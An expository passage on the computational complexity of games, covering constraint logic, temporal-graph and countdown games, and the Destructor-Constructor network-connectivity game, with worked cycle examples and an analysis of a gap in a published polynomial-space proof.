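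If each edge can be reversed only once, two-player Constraint Logic lasts at most as many moves as there are edges, and it is PSPACE-complete. If edges can be reversed repeatedly, it is EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof for the repeated version starts from an EXPTIME-complete formula game by Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra. The players take turns changing at most one of their own variables, and the first player wins if a given formula ever becomes true. This makes it a safety game for the second player, who must keep the formula false forever.

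Demaine and Hearn's table also covers games with no players, in which every move is forced. These are P-complete if each edge can be reversed only once and PSPACE-complete otherwise. The unbounded version is still PSPACE-complete with one player, as we would expect from Savitch's theorem.

Team games with hidden information are at the other end of their table. The bounded version is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems that nondeterministic machines can solve in exponential time. The unbounded version is undecidable even though the board is finite. The board must eventually return to an earlier state, but the players may not know when it does, so they may need to remember the whole history to play well.

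Small changes to the rules of chess can move it from one complexity class to another. Mennicke (2025), in *Polynomial Space and Games*, points out that the EXPTIME-completeness result omits the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. With that rule, a game lasts only polynomially many moves, because captures and pawn moves eventually run out. Depth-first search then needs only polynomial memory. If the rules instead forbid repeating a board position, chess becomes complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A position must then include the set of boards that have already occurred, and this set can be exponentially large.

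### Edges that are available only at certain times

A game on a temporal graph, in which each edge is available only at certain times, can have both a listed and a compact description. Every move takes one unit of time, and the player whose turn it is must move the token along an edge available then. A position consists of the token's vertex and the current time.

In *Temporal Explorability Games*, Austin and colleagues compare two ways of specifying when edges are available. An explicit description gives a separate graph for each moment. Copying every vertex once for each moment turns this into an ordinary game on a listed graph of polynomial size, so reachability remains P-complete with two players and NL-complete with one.

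A symbolic description instead gives a formula for each edge, such as "$5 \leq x \leq 10$" or "$x$ is a multiple of 7 and greater than 100", where $x$ is the time. Writing the time $2^{50}$ takes only 51 binary digits, so copying the vertices for every moment can produce exponentially many positions. Reachability is then PSPACE-complete with one or two players.

Austin and colleagues prove hardness for one player by using the binary digits of the current time to store the truth values of a formula's variables. If the player may wait at any vertex for as long as they like, the problem is only NP-complete, because they never need to return to a vertex to use up time. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess a short path and the time of each move.

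With two players, attacks may take exponentially many moves and both sides may have real choices. Neither depth-first search nor guessing a path fits into polynomial memory, but Austin, Bose and Totzke (2023), in *Parity Games on Temporal Graphs*, give another method. They begin with a game in which the attacker must have the token in a target set $F$ at exactly time $T$. Let $W_t$ be the set of vertices from which he can achieve this if the token is there at time $t$. Then $W_T = F$, and the earlier sets follow by working backwards:

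$$W_t = \{v \in V_A : \text{some edge available at time } t \text{ leads from } v \text{ into } W_{t+1}\}$$
$$\cup\ \{v \in V_D : \text{every edge available at time } t \text{ leads from } v \text{ into } W_{t+1}\}.$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_D$ are the vertices where the attacker and the defender move, and we assume that every vertex has at least one available edge at each time before $T$. Unlike the attractor, the sets computed for each time can lose vertices as well as gain them, because being able to reach the target sooner doesn't guarantee being able to reach it at time $T$.

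Suppose the attacker can move from $a$ to $b$ or to the target $f$. From $b$, the defender can move to $a$ or stay at $b$, and the only edge from $f$ leads back to $a$. All the edges are always available. One step before time $T$, the attacker can win only from $a$, so $W_{T-1}=\{a\}$. Two steps before, the attacker can win only from $f$, because its edge leads to $a$, while the defender can avoid $a$ by staying at $b$. The sets therefore alternate between $\{f\}$ and $\{a\}$. Starting from $a$ at time 0, the attacker wins if $T$ is odd and loses if $T$ is even.

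Each set depends only on the one after it, so the algorithm can erase $W_{t+1}$ once it has computed $W_t$. Apart from a little working space, it needs one bit per vertex and a clock of about $\log_2 T$ bits. For 100 vertices and $T=2^{50}$, the set and the clock take about 150 bits, though the computation takes $2^{50}$ steps. In an ordinary reachability game, where the attacker may reach $F$ at any time up to $T$, the algorithm also adds the vertices of $F$ to every set.

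The method also works for safety games that last forever if the available edges repeat with some period $K$. Only the time within the period matters, so there are at most $|V| \cdot K$ different positions, where $|V|$ is the number of vertices. An attacker who can win needs fewer moves than that, so the algorithm can set $T=|V| \cdot K$ and work backwards. Even if $K$ is exponential, the clock needs only polynomially many bits. Austin, Bose and Totzke use a more complicated argument to prove that parity games with periodic edge times are also in PSPACE.

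The hardness proof uses the fact that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether there is any time $T$ at which the attacker can force the token to be in $F$. For each $T$, consider the set of vertices from which the attacker can do this in exactly $T$ steps. Each set determines the next, and there are only $2^{|V|}$ sets of vertices, so the sequence must repeat within $2^{|V|}$ steps. If some $T$ works, then one no larger than $2^{|V|}$ works too. The reduction adds a new starting vertex where the attacker can wait before entering the original game, and fixes the target time just above this limit. By choosing how long to wait, the attacker chooses how much time is left for the original game. The target time takes only about $|V|$ binary digits to write down, so the problem with a fixed time is also PSPACE-hard.

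This method relies on the clock advancing by one at every move. *Model Checking Probabilistic Timed Automata with One or Two Clocks* (Jurdziński, Sproston and Laroussinie, 2008) introduced countdown games, in which the players can affect how fast the clock runs. A position consists of a vertex and a counter. The attacker chooses a number $d$, no larger than the counter, that labels at least one outgoing edge. The defender picks one of the edges labelled $d$, and the counter falls by $d$. The attacker wins if the counter reaches exactly zero, and the defender wins if it gets stuck above zero. *History-Constrained Systems* (2026) describes this as a concisely represented reachability game.

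*Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (Jančar, Osička and Sawa, 2020) gives an example of a variant in which each vertex belongs to one player. At the attacker's vertex, he can subtract 24 and stay there, or subtract 1 and hand over to the defender. At her vertex, she subtracts 3 or 25 until the counter is too small for either. The attacker wins from his vertex exactly when the counter leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. He subtracts 24 until the counter is at most 25, then subtracts 1 and hands over. The counter is now a multiple of 3 no larger than 24, so the defender can only subtract 3 until it reaches zero. If he hands over with a larger counter, she can subtract 25 at some point and keep it from reaching zero.

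An algorithm can still work out the winners row by row, with one row for each counter value. But if the largest number on an edge is $m$, each row can depend on any of the $m$ rows before it. Since the numbers are written in binary, $m$ can be exponential in the length of the description, and the algorithm may have to keep exponentially many rows. Countdown games are EXPTIME-complete. Jančar and colleagues prove that the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete if the attacker may also choose the starting value of the counter.

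## What are the rules of the game of keeping a network connected?

In the network game, Destructor deletes nodes one at a time, and Constructor tries to keep the remaining nodes connected forever. Grüner and colleagues describe each game by an initial network and a finite set of rules for Constructor. The rules let her restore deleted nodes, and in some versions create new ones, but only with the help of nodes that Destructor cannot delete.

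### Nodes, edges and labels

A network has a finite set $V$ of nodes, joined by undirected edges that form a set $E$. Some of the nodes are active and the others are deleted. An active node is strong if Destructor cannot delete it and weak if he can. Every node, active or deleted, also carries a label from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. Formally, a network is

$$G = (V, E, A, S, (P_a)_{a \in \Sigma}), \qquad S \subseteq A \subseteq V,$$

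where $A$ is the set of active nodes, $S$ is the set of strong nodes, and $P_a$ is the set of nodes with the label $a$.

A strong node represents a place where the network's operator currently has maintenance resources, such as a repair crew. Labels can represent the data that users send through the network. Constructor plays for both the operator and the users, so the game has only two players.

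The network is connected if a path of active nodes joins every two active nodes. Deleted nodes don't count, so Constructor doesn't have to keep every node active. A network with only one active node is connected. A deleted node keeps its label and its place in the plan, and if Constructor restores it, its old edges work again.

Only nodes can fail in this model. To represent a communication line that can fail, one can add a node in the middle of the line for Destructor to delete.

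### What the players may do

The players take turns, starting with Destructor. Destructor either deletes one weak node or skips his turn, and Constructor either applies one of her rules or skips hers. The three types of rule are relabelling, movement and creation.

A relabelling rule $\langle a, b \rightarrow c, d \rangle$ changes the labels of two adjacent active nodes from $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and $d$. For example, if one node has the label $m$, for a message, and its neighbour has the blank label $\square$, Constructor can send the message to the neighbour with the rule $\langle m, \square \rightarrow \square, m \rangle$. A rule may contain several such changes, which she makes one after another in the same turn. The game allows this because a real network can carry many messages at once.

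Relabelling can make another rule applicable, although it cannot itself repair a network. Suppose a strong node $s$ has the label "wait", its weak neighbour $u$ has the label "go", and strength may only move from a "go" node to a "wait" node. Constructor cannot yet move the strength of $s$ to $u$. If she has a rule that swaps the two labels, she can use it this turn and move the strength on her next turn, but Destructor gets another deletion in between.

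A movement rule $\langle a \xrightarrow{\text{move}} b \rangle$ shifts strength from a strong node labelled $a$ to an adjacent node labelled $b$ that is not strong. The first node becomes weak but stays active. The second node becomes strong, and if it was deleted, the move restores it. This is the only way to restore a node, so Constructor needs a strong node next to the deleted one.

Restoring a node can be a mistake. Suppose three nodes lie in a row, $a$–$b$–$c$, only $b$ is strong, and Destructor deletes $a$. If Constructor restores $a$ by moving the strength of $b$ there, $b$ becomes weak. Destructor then deletes $b$ and separates $a$ from $c$. Constructor should have skipped her turn, because $b$ and $c$ were still connected and Destructor could not delete $b$.

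A creation rule adds a node that was never in the network. Constructor chooses a set of strong nodes with the labels that the rule requires, and the new node gets an edge to each of them. The chosen nodes don't have to be adjacent to one another. The rule sets the new node's label and may change the labels of the chosen nodes. It is called weak creation if the new node is weak and strong creation if the new node is strong. Creation requires more resources than restoration, since connecting a new node to five others requires all five to be strong.

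The two offices and two relays from the beginning show the difference. Let the offices A and B be strong, with labels that prevent their strength from moving, and let the relays x and y be weak. Constructor cannot restore a relay in this version. But if she has a weak creation rule for the two offices, she can replace each relay that Destructor deletes with a new one connected to both. Two relays are then working at the start of each of his turns, so she wins. With a strong creation rule, she needs to create only one relay, because he can never delete it and she can skip from then on.

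Labels can also limit how often she uses a rule. Suppose A starts with the label "stock", and the creation rule requires that label and changes it to "empty". She can then create only one new relay. Destructor deletes x, she creates z, and he deletes y. She now has no rule left to apply, so he deletes z and wins.

Grüner and colleagues give a larger example in which two fixed clients communicate over unreliable nodes, and the operator has two mobile maintenance resources. If the resources can only move, Destructor wins. If they can also create a weak node between them, Constructor wins by creating a new connection whenever Destructor deletes one. The number of nodes may then grow without limit, because the deleted nodes remain part of the network.

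### The safety problem and two restricted versions

An input to the dynamic safety problem is a pair $(G,R)$, where $G$ is a connected initial network and $R$ is Constructor's set of rules. To win, Constructor must keep the network connected after every move. She loses if Destructor disconnects it, even if she could reconnect it on her next turn.

A game is non-expanding if $R$ contains no creation rule. The set of nodes then stays fixed. Each node is deleted, weak or strong, and has one of $|\Sigma|$ labels, so a network of $n$ nodes has at most $(3|\Sigma|)^n$ states.

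In an unlabelled game, every node has the same blank label, and the only rule is $\langle \square \xrightarrow{\text{move}} \square \rangle$. Constructor may move the strength of any strong node to any neighbour that is not strong, and she has no other moves except skipping. The number $k$ of strong nodes never changes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to place them, and each of the other nodes is either weak or deleted, so the number of possible networks is

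$$\binom{n}{k} \cdot 2^{n-k}.$$

With 32 nodes, two of them strong, this is about 533 billion. The safety problem is undecidable when all rule types are allowed, but PSPACE-complete for non-expanding games and for unlabelled games.

### Where the model came from

The network game developed from the sabotage game, in which a traveller tries to reach a goal in a graph while an opponent destroys edges. Johan van Benthem's *An Essay on Sabotage and Obstruction* (2005) used such games to study how much harder a computational task becomes when an opponent tries to prevent it. The *Network Games BibTeX-file*, a bibliography with abstracts, dates his proposal to 2002.

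*Graph Games and Logic Design* describes a version with two players, Traveler and Demon. In each round, Demon cuts one edge anywhere in the graph, and Traveler then moves along one of the remaining edges. She wins if she reaches her goal and loses if she gets stuck. Each cut is permanent, so the game lasts at most as many rounds as the graph has edges.

*Maker-Breaker Sabotage Game* (Jakovac, Klavžar and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of this game in which the traveller has no destination but tries to visit as many vertices as possible without using an edge twice. If the graph has at least four vertices and an edge between every two of them, she can visit all but one. Her opponent can keep her from reaching one vertex by always cutting the edge between it and her current position.

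Frank Radmacher and Wolfgang Thomas added repair in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Analysis of Dynamic Networks* (2008). They introduced two players, Destructor and Constructor, and let Constructor restore and create nodes. They asked whether she could achieve certain kinds of connectivity. The game was now about the whole network rather than one traveller's journey, and it could go on forever because Constructor could undo damage. Grüner joined them for the 2011 paper, which extended their results on which versions are decidable and how hard they are. Grüner and colleagues published a journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2013.

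### A test for positions that are already lost

Constructor's moves cannot disconnect a connected network; only a deletion can. Relabelling and skipping don't change which nodes are active, and any node she restores or creates is adjacent to one that is already active.

A cut node is an active node whose removal would disconnect the remaining active nodes. If some cut node is weak when Destructor is about to move, he deletes it and wins at once. If every cut node is strong, the network stays connected whatever he deletes next. So Constructor wins exactly when she can ensure that, at the start of each of his turns,

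$$\{\text{cut nodes}\} \subseteq S.$$

In the attractor computation, disconnected networks have rank 0, and connected networks with a weak cut node have rank 1 when it is Destructor's turn. Checking for a weak cut node therefore identifies a lost position one move before the network disconnects. The check is quick because John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan's 1973 algorithm finds all the cut nodes in time proportional to the size of the network.

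Constructor has therefore lost if it is Destructor's turn and there are more cut nodes than strong nodes. A row of $m \geq 3$ active nodes has $m-2$ cut nodes, because every node except the two at the ends is a cut node. With one strong node, she therefore loses on any row of four or more. On a row of three, she survives his next deletion only if the middle node is strong.

Constructor can still lose from a network that passes the test, because every reply to Destructor's next deletion may leave a weak cut node. But if the strong nodes are connected to one another without weak nodes, and every weak node is adjacent to a strong one, Constructor can safely skip every remaining turn. Destructor can delete only weak nodes, and the remaining nodes stay connected without them.

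### A cycle of four nodes

One example is an unlabelled game on a cycle of four active nodes, numbered 1 to 4 in order, in which only node 1 is strong. Its neighbours are nodes 2 and 4, and node 3 is opposite. No node is a cut node yet, because removing any one leaves the other three connected in a row.

If Destructor deletes 3, the remaining nodes form the row 2–1–4. The strong node, 1, is adjacent to both others, so Constructor can skip forever.

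If he deletes 2, the remaining row is 1–4–3, and its middle node is weak. If she skipped, he could delete 4 and separate 1 from 3, so she moves the strength from 1 to 4. He can no longer delete 4, which connects the other two nodes, so she can skip from then on. If he deletes 4 instead of 2, she moves the strength to 2 for the same reason.

When Destructor deletes node 2, Constructor can also reply by moving the strength from node 1 to node 2 and restoring node 2. All four nodes are then active again and one is strong, as at the start, so she can answer his next deletion in the same way. If Destructor skips at the start, she skips too, and nothing changes. Constructor therefore wins.

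### A cycle of five nodes

With one more node, Destructor wins in two deletions. Number the nodes 1 to 5 around the cycle, and let node 1 be the strong one again. Its neighbours are 2 and 5. Destructor deletes 3, which leaves the row

$$4 - 5 - 1 - 2.$$

Constructor cannot restore 3, because its neighbours are 2 and 4 and neither is strong. The row has two cut nodes, 5 and 1, and she has only one strong node. She has three possible replies:

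| Constructor's reply | Strong node afterwards | Weak cut nodes | A winning deletion for Destructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 1 | 5 | 5, which separates 4 from 1 and 2 |
| Move strength from 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 and 5 | 5, which separates 4 from 1 and 2 |
| Move strength from 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 | 1, which separates 2 from 4 and 5 |

Each of her replies leaves a weak cut node, so he wins with his next deletion. The initial position has rank 3 because the win takes three moves, counting his first deletion, her reply and his second deletion.

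Destructor has to choose his first deletion carefully. If he deletes 2, which is adjacent to the strong node, Constructor can restore it by moving the strength to 2, which completes the cycle again. This is her only good reply, because any other leaves the row 1–5–4–3, which has two cut nodes, at most one of them strong.

The same attack works on every longer cycle with one strong node. Destructor deletes a node that is not adjacent to the strong one, so Constructor cannot restore it, and a row of at least four nodes remains. On a cycle of three, Constructor can skip forever because all the nodes are adjacent. One strong node is therefore enough on cycles of three or four nodes but not on longer ones.

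With a second strong node, Constructor can keep the cycle of five connected, wherever the two strong nodes start. Whenever Destructor deletes a node adjacent to a strong one, Constructor restores it by moving strength there, which gives a complete cycle with two strong nodes again. The only node he can delete that has no strong neighbour is the one opposite two adjacent strong nodes. The remaining four nodes then form a row with the strong nodes in the middle, and Constructor can skip every turn from then on.

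## Why can the attacker be assumed to delete a node on every turn?

Destructor may skip his turn, but he gains nothing by waiting for Constructor to move a strong node away from where she needs it, because she may skip too. Grüner and colleagues call a strategy of Destructor strict if he deletes a node on every turn as long as a weak node is left. Remark 3.2 of their paper states that if Destructor wins a safety game, he also has a strict winning strategy. To decide who wins, we can therefore ignore his option to skip while he still has a node to delete.

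The remark guarantees only that some deletion keeps Destructor's win, and other deletions can be worse than a skip. Take a row of four active nodes, $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, in which only $b$ is strong. Destructor can win at once by deleting $c$. If he deletes $d$ instead, the strong node $b$ connects the remaining nodes $a$ and $c$, and Constructor can skip forever. If he deletes $a$, she moves the strength from $b$ to $c$ and is just as safe. A skip would have been better than either of these deletions, because Constructor can't protect both $b$ and $c$ with one strong node, so he could still have won on his next turn.

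### The proof

Suppose Destructor has a winning strategy. Then he also has a positional winning strategy $\sigma$. Suppose a play following $\sigma$ reaches a network $N$ on his turn, the network has been connected throughout the play, and he skips at $N$ under $\sigma$.

Constructor can skip as well, so the network is still $N$ on Destructor's next turn. Since his choice under $\sigma$ depends only on the current network, he skips again. If Constructor keeps skipping too, the network never changes, so it stays connected and she wins. This contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ is a winning strategy. So under a positional winning strategy, Destructor never skips before he has won.

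If $N$ has no weak node left, Destructor must skip because he has no other legal move, and the definition of a strict strategy allows this. By the same argument, he has then lost, since all the active nodes are strong and Constructor can skip forever. A winning attack therefore never reaches such a position while the network is connected.

The strategy $\sigma$ may still include skips at networks that plays following it never reach, or reach only after the attacker has won. We replace each such skip with the deletion of any weak node, if there is one. This doesn't change play before he wins, so the new strategy also wins, and it is strict.

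The proof doesn't depend on which rules Constructor has, as long as she may skip. The remark therefore also holds when she can relabel and create nodes, including in the version whose safety problem is undecidable.

If Constructor can keep the network connected against an opponent who must delete a node whenever he can, she can also keep it connected against one who sometimes skips his turn. She answers each skip with a skip and otherwise plays as if the skips had never happened. The same networks then occur as in a game without skips, except that some of them last for several turns.

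The proof by repetition assumes that Constructor may skip her turn, that she wins any endless connected play, and that Destructor needs only a positional strategy.

### If Constructor has to move

Suppose an unlabelled game is played on a path $u$–$v$–$w$, where $u$ and $v$ are strong and $w$ is deleted. Destructor has nothing to delete, so he skips. If Constructor may skip too, she is safe forever.

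Now suppose she must move whenever she has a legal move. Since $u$ and $v$ are already strong, her only move is from $v$ to $w$, which restores $w$ and makes $v$ weak. Destructor then deletes $v$, separates $u$ from $w$ and wins. Chess players call this zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be fine if she didn't have to move.

In this example, a network without weak nodes is no longer safe for Constructor. The example is still consistent with the remark, because a strict strategy allows Destructor to skip when he has nothing to delete. A row of three active nodes, $a$–$b$–$c$, with only $b$ strong, is a counterexample to the remark. If Destructor skips, Constructor has to move the strength to $a$ or $c$. This makes $b$ weak, so Destructor deletes it and wins.

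If Destructor starts with a deletion instead, he can't win. Suppose he deletes $a$. Constructor can then move the strength back and forth between $b$ and $c$ forever, never restoring $a$. Destructor can delete whichever of $b$ and $c$ is weak, but her next move restores it. After the first deletion, only $b$ and $c$ are ever active, and they are adjacent, so the network stays connected. Deleting $c$ first fails for the same reason. So when moves are compulsory, Destructor can win from this row only by skipping, even though he has two weak nodes to delete.

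A relabelling rule can restore Constructor's ability to skip a turn. If two adjacent active nodes have the labels $a$ and $b$, applying the rule $\langle a, b \rightarrow a, b \rangle$ counts as a move but leaves the network unchanged.

### If an endless play counts for Destructor

Skipping every turn is a good strategy for a player who wins if the play never ends. In the reachability game, that player is Destructor, because Constructor has to connect a disconnected network.

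In a reachability game, Destructor may need to skip. Suppose the network consists of a strong node $s$ and a weak node $t$, with no edge between them. Constructor can't do anything, since $s$ has no neighbour. If Destructor deletes $t$, only $s$ remains and the network counts as connected, so Constructor wins. If he skips forever, the network stays disconnected and he wins.

Now Constructor is the player who never needs to skip. As Grüner and colleagues point out, if she skips, Destructor can skip too, leaving the same disconnected network. Under a positional strategy she would then skip again and never connect it. If none of her rules applies, she has to skip, but then she has already lost, because Destructor can leave the network as it is.

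This helps count moves in the unlabelled game. If Constructor never skips, every turn shifts the strength of some strong node. With three strong nodes and 300 turns, at least one strength must have moved at least 100 times. Grüner and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the length of the game from a limit on the useful moves of each strength.

In the sabotage game, the player who deletes edges also wins if play never ends. The original rules make him delete an edge on every turn, so play always ends. *Games for Learning* (Gierasimczuk, Kurzen and Velázquez-Quesada, 2009) studies a version in which a learner moves through a graph of hypotheses towards the correct one and a teacher removes edges. It shows that letting the teacher skip deletions doesn't change who wins.

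If the teacher is trying to keep the learner from the goal, the proof relies on the fact that removing an edge never gives the learner a new move. It can't use repetition, because the teacher wins if the game goes on forever. Suppose the learner can win when she has to remove an edge on every turn. If she skips a turn, he pretends that she has removed some edge and follows his winning strategy on the smaller graph. Every edge he needs there also exists in the real graph. If she later removes the edge he has been ignoring, he can pretend that she has removed a different one.

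Gierasimczuk and colleagues also consider a helpful teacher and an unwilling learner, where the teacher wins if the learner reaches the goal. She doesn't need the skip to avoid cutting off the goal, because if she can win at all, she always has a harmless edge to remove. If some edge lies on no route from the learner's vertex to the goal, she removes that one. Otherwise, she traces a shortest route to the goal until she finds a vertex where another edge branches off, and removes that edge. Any route that used it can continue along the shortest route instead, so no vertex loses its connection to the goal.

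Whether repetition helps or hurts a player depends on the aim of the game. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes a version in which the runner and her opponent choose edges simultaneously, and nothing changes if they choose the same edge. This hurts a runner who wants to reach a goal, because she may never leave her starting vertex. It helps her in another version, where she only has to avoid getting stuck too early.

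### If Destructor has to remember the past

A winning strategy with memory can include skips. In the row of four with one strong node, Destructor could skip ten times, then delete a weak cut node and still win, because Constructor can't protect both cut nodes however often she moves. So the claim that a winning strategy never skips is true only of positional strategies. The remark still holds, since he could have left out the skips.

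The ranks from the attractor computation give a second proof that doesn't start from a positional strategy. Suppose Destructor is about to move in a connected network $N$, and this position has rank $r$. If he skips, the network is still $N$ but it is Constructor's turn. That position joins the attractor only after every position she can move to has joined. One of her moves is to skip, which leads back to the position of rank $r$, so the position after his skip has rank at least

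$$r+1.$$

A skip therefore takes the attacker further from the win. If he lowers the rank with every move, he deletes a node on every turn, so an attack that wins as quickly as possible never skips.

Destructor may need to skip a turn if the winner depends on when something happens. Take a row of three weak nodes, $a$–$b$–$c$, with no strong nodes, so that Constructor can only skip. Suppose Destructor wins only if the network first becomes disconnected on his second turn. He has to skip once and then delete $b$. Deleting $b$ immediately is too early, and deleting $a$ or $c$ leaves two adjacent nodes that he can never separate. So no strict strategy wins this game. Neither does a positional one, because he has to act differently on his first two turns although the network is the same on both.

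We could make positional strategies sufficient again by including a turn counter in each position. But then the game wouldn't return to the same position when both players skip, because the counter would have gone up. The repetition argument fails for the same reason in games on temporal graphs, where time passes even if the token stays at its vertex.

### Strict play can still last a long time

A strict strategy makes Destructor delete a weak node on every turn. If Constructor then skips, relabels or moves strength to an active node, the number of weak nodes stays one lower than before the deletion. If she can neither restore deleted nodes nor create weak ones, the outcome on a network with $w$ weak nodes is decided after at most $w$ deletions, because by then either Destructor has disconnected the network or all the remaining nodes are strong.

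Restoring a node cancels this progress. When strength moves to a deleted node, the node it came from becomes weak, so there are as many weak nodes as before the deletion. On a cycle of four nodes with one strong node, Destructor can delete a neighbour of the strong node on every turn and Constructor can restore it every time, so the game never ends even though Destructor plays strictly.

Even a winning strict strategy can take many more deletions than necessary. On the cycle of five with node 1 strong, Destructor can win in two deletions, but suppose he deletes node 2 first instead. Constructor restores it by moving the strength there. He then deletes nodes 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and she restores each in the same way. Once node 5 is strong, he deletes node 2 again, which is now out of the strong node's reach, and he wins with his next deletion, the sixth. If Constructor replies differently along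 the way, Destructor deletes a weak cut node and wins sooner.

This strategy is strict and positional, because the place of the strong node determines which node he deletes from the complete cycle. On a cycle of 100 nodes, the same detour would waste 99 deletions.

A positional winning strategy puts some limit on such detours. The same network can't occur twice on Destructor's turn before he wins, since Constructor could then keep repeating the moves that led from the first occurrence to the second, and Destructor would never win. With a fixed set of nodes, the number of deletions is therefore at most the number of possible networks, but this can be exponential in the number of nodes. To get a polynomial limit, Grüner and colleagues also have to remove unnecessary deletions from Destructor's strategy.

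## Why can the network game be decided in polynomial space?

According to Grüner and colleagues, if Constructor has no weak creation rules and Destructor can win, Destructor can do so with polynomially many deletions. A depth-first search can then find the winner using only polynomial memory, as in any game with short attacks. The bound on deletions comes from Lemma 3.3, which limits how often Constructor can move each strength while the number of weak nodes stays the same, and Lemma 3.4, which adds up these limits. The published proof of Lemma 3.3 has a gap, and the result depends on closing it.

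### The level

We can assume that Destructor plays a strict strategy, so Constructor can prolong the game only by making up for each weak node that Destructor deletes.

When Destructor is about to move, the level of a network is its number of weak nodes. Suppose the level is $w$ and he deletes a weak node, which leaves $w-1$. The level at his next turn depends on Constructor's reply:

| Constructor's reply | Effect on the weak nodes | Level at Destructor's next turn |
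|---|---|---|
| Skip or relabel | None | $w-1$ |
| Move strength to a weak node | One node becomes strong and another becomes weak | $w-1$ |
| Move strength to a deleted node | The node it leaves becomes weak | $w$ |
| Create a strong node | None | $w-1$ |
| Create a weak node | The new node is weak | $w$ |

No reply raises the level. Without weak creation, the only reply that keeps it the same is restoring a deleted node. Weak creation would also keep the level the same, but it would add a new node each time, so the network could grow without limit. The proof requires a limit on the number of nodes.

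The proof must also define a level for the networks that occur after a deletion and before Constructor's reply. Grüner and colleagues define it as the number of weak nodes minus 1, but their argument works only with plus 1. With plus 1, the deletion leaves the level unchanged, and only Constructor's reply can lower it.

A cycle of six nodes shows the difference. Number the nodes 1 to 6 around the cycle, and let the opposite nodes 1 and 4 be strong. Destructor starts by deleting 2, which leaves the row 3–4–5–6–1. This row has three cut nodes, and Constructor has only two strengths, so she must restore 2. She can do this only by moving the strength of 1 there, because 3, the other neighbour of 2, is weak. The cycle is complete again, but now nodes 2 and 4 are strong, and node 6 has no strong neighbour. Destructor deletes 6, and Constructor can't restore it. The row 1–2–3–4–5 again has three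 cut nodes, so he wins with his third deletion whatever she does. If she skips, the levels are as follows:

| Network | Who moves next | Weak nodes | Level with minus 1 | Level with plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Destructor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After he deletes 2 | Constructor | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After she restores 2 | Destructor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After he deletes 6 | Constructor | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After she skips | Destructor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
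| After he deletes 3 | He has won | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With minus 1, the level falls to 2 and then rises back to 4, but the proof relies on the level never rising. With plus 1, it stays at 4 until Constructor skips.

### What can happen at one level

While the level stays the same, each round consists of one deletion and one restoration. Constructor can't relabel or create nodes without lowering the level. So the numbers of strong, weak and deleted nodes are the same at each of Destructor's turns, and only their places change.

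There may still be an enormous number of possible networks. With 100 nodes, of which 10 are strong, 45 weak and 45 deleted, the number of ways to place them is

$$\frac{100!}{10! \cdot 45! \cdot 45!} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{39}.$$

An attack could in principle pass through exponentially many different networks without leaving this level. To get a better limit, Grüner and colleagues track each strength separately, as if it were a token that Constructor moves from node to node.

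For each level, let $n$ be the number of nodes in the first network at that level, and let $d$ be the number of those nodes that are deleted. By Lemma 3.3, if Destructor can win, he has a single strict winning strategy that lets Constructor shift each strength at most $n \cdot d$ times at each level.

The cycle of six is a counterexample to that exact limit. No node is deleted at the start, so $d=0$ and the lemma would allow no shifts at level 4. But every weak node has a strong neighbour, so Constructor can shift a strength to restore whichever node Destructor deletes first. The mistake is small, and the counting in the proof supports a limit of $n(d+1)$ instead.

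During a level, every shift of a given strength takes it to a deleted node, since any other shift would lower the level. At most $d$ of these shifts go to nodes that have stayed deleted since before the level began, because once Constructor restores such a node, it can only become deleted again if Destructor deletes it during the level. All the other shifts go to nodes that Destructor has deleted during the level.

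The shifts to old deleted nodes divide the other shifts into at most $d+1$ stretches. If the strength makes at least $n(d+1)$ shifts altogether, at least one stretch contains $n$ or more. Over $n$ shifts, the strength occupies $n+1$ places, including its starting place. There are only $n$ nodes, so it must return to one of them. It has then gone round a loop, and Destructor deleted every node the strength entered on that loop during this level.

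If Destructor can always avoid such loops, there are fewer than $n(d+1)$ shifts of each strength at that level. On the cycle of six, this bound allows up to five shifts of each strength at level 4, although Destructor needs only one of them to win.

### Removing a loop

Suppose a strength moves around a loop of $m$ nodes. Destructor has used a turn to delete each of these nodes, and Constructor has restored them all. Grüner and colleagues argue that at least one of the $m$ deletions was unnecessary, so Destructor can leave it out.

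Destructor can't have gained from keeping the nodes deleted, because Constructor restored them. Grüner and colleagues then consider whether he needed to delete them to stop her from applying a rule in the meantime. Her movement and creation rules depend on labels, edges and strong nodes. The loop changes no labels or edges, and she can restore its nodes with the same strength each time without moving any of the others. They conclude that the deletions don't restrict what she can create or move.

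Relabelling needs a separate argument because Constructor can relabel only active nodes, so Destructor could delete a node to prevent her from changing its label. Suppose he had to delete all $m$ nodes of the loop for this reason. Constructor could then send the strength round the loop repeatedly. Each circuit would take her $m$ turns, and the deletions would also take him $m$ turns, so he would never have time to attack anything else. She would stay connected forever, which contradicts the assumption that his strategy wins.

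At least one deletion must therefore be unnecessary. Destructor skips it and deletes the next weak node that he would have deleted under his old strategy. Grüner and colleagues repeat this for every loop until no strength exceeds the limit at any level.

The argument is clearest if Constructor moves only one strength during the loop and Destructor deletes exactly the nodes that the strength enters. For example, if Constructor moves the only strength all the way around a five-node cycle, the network is the same as before, so he has made no progress.

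### A loop that affects another strength

The claim that a deletion in the loop must be unnecessary needs the most care, because Constructor may move other strengths while the first one is going around, and the network may be different when it returns.

The cycle of six shows that a deletion can be useful even if Constructor restores the node at once. Destructor's deletion of node 2 drives a strength away from node 1, which leaves node 6 without a strong neighbour. Destructor can't win without first driving some strength to a new place. Even when a strength goes round a complete loop, its absence along the way may have forced Constructor to move another strength.

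Suppose she could restore a node $x$ with either of two strengths, and Destructor needs her to use the second. If he deletes $x$ immediately, she uses the first. He might instead drive the first strength away from $x$, delete $x$ so that only the second can restore it, and then drive the first strength back. The first strength is then back where it started, but the second has moved, and each of the deletions may have been necessary to achieve this.

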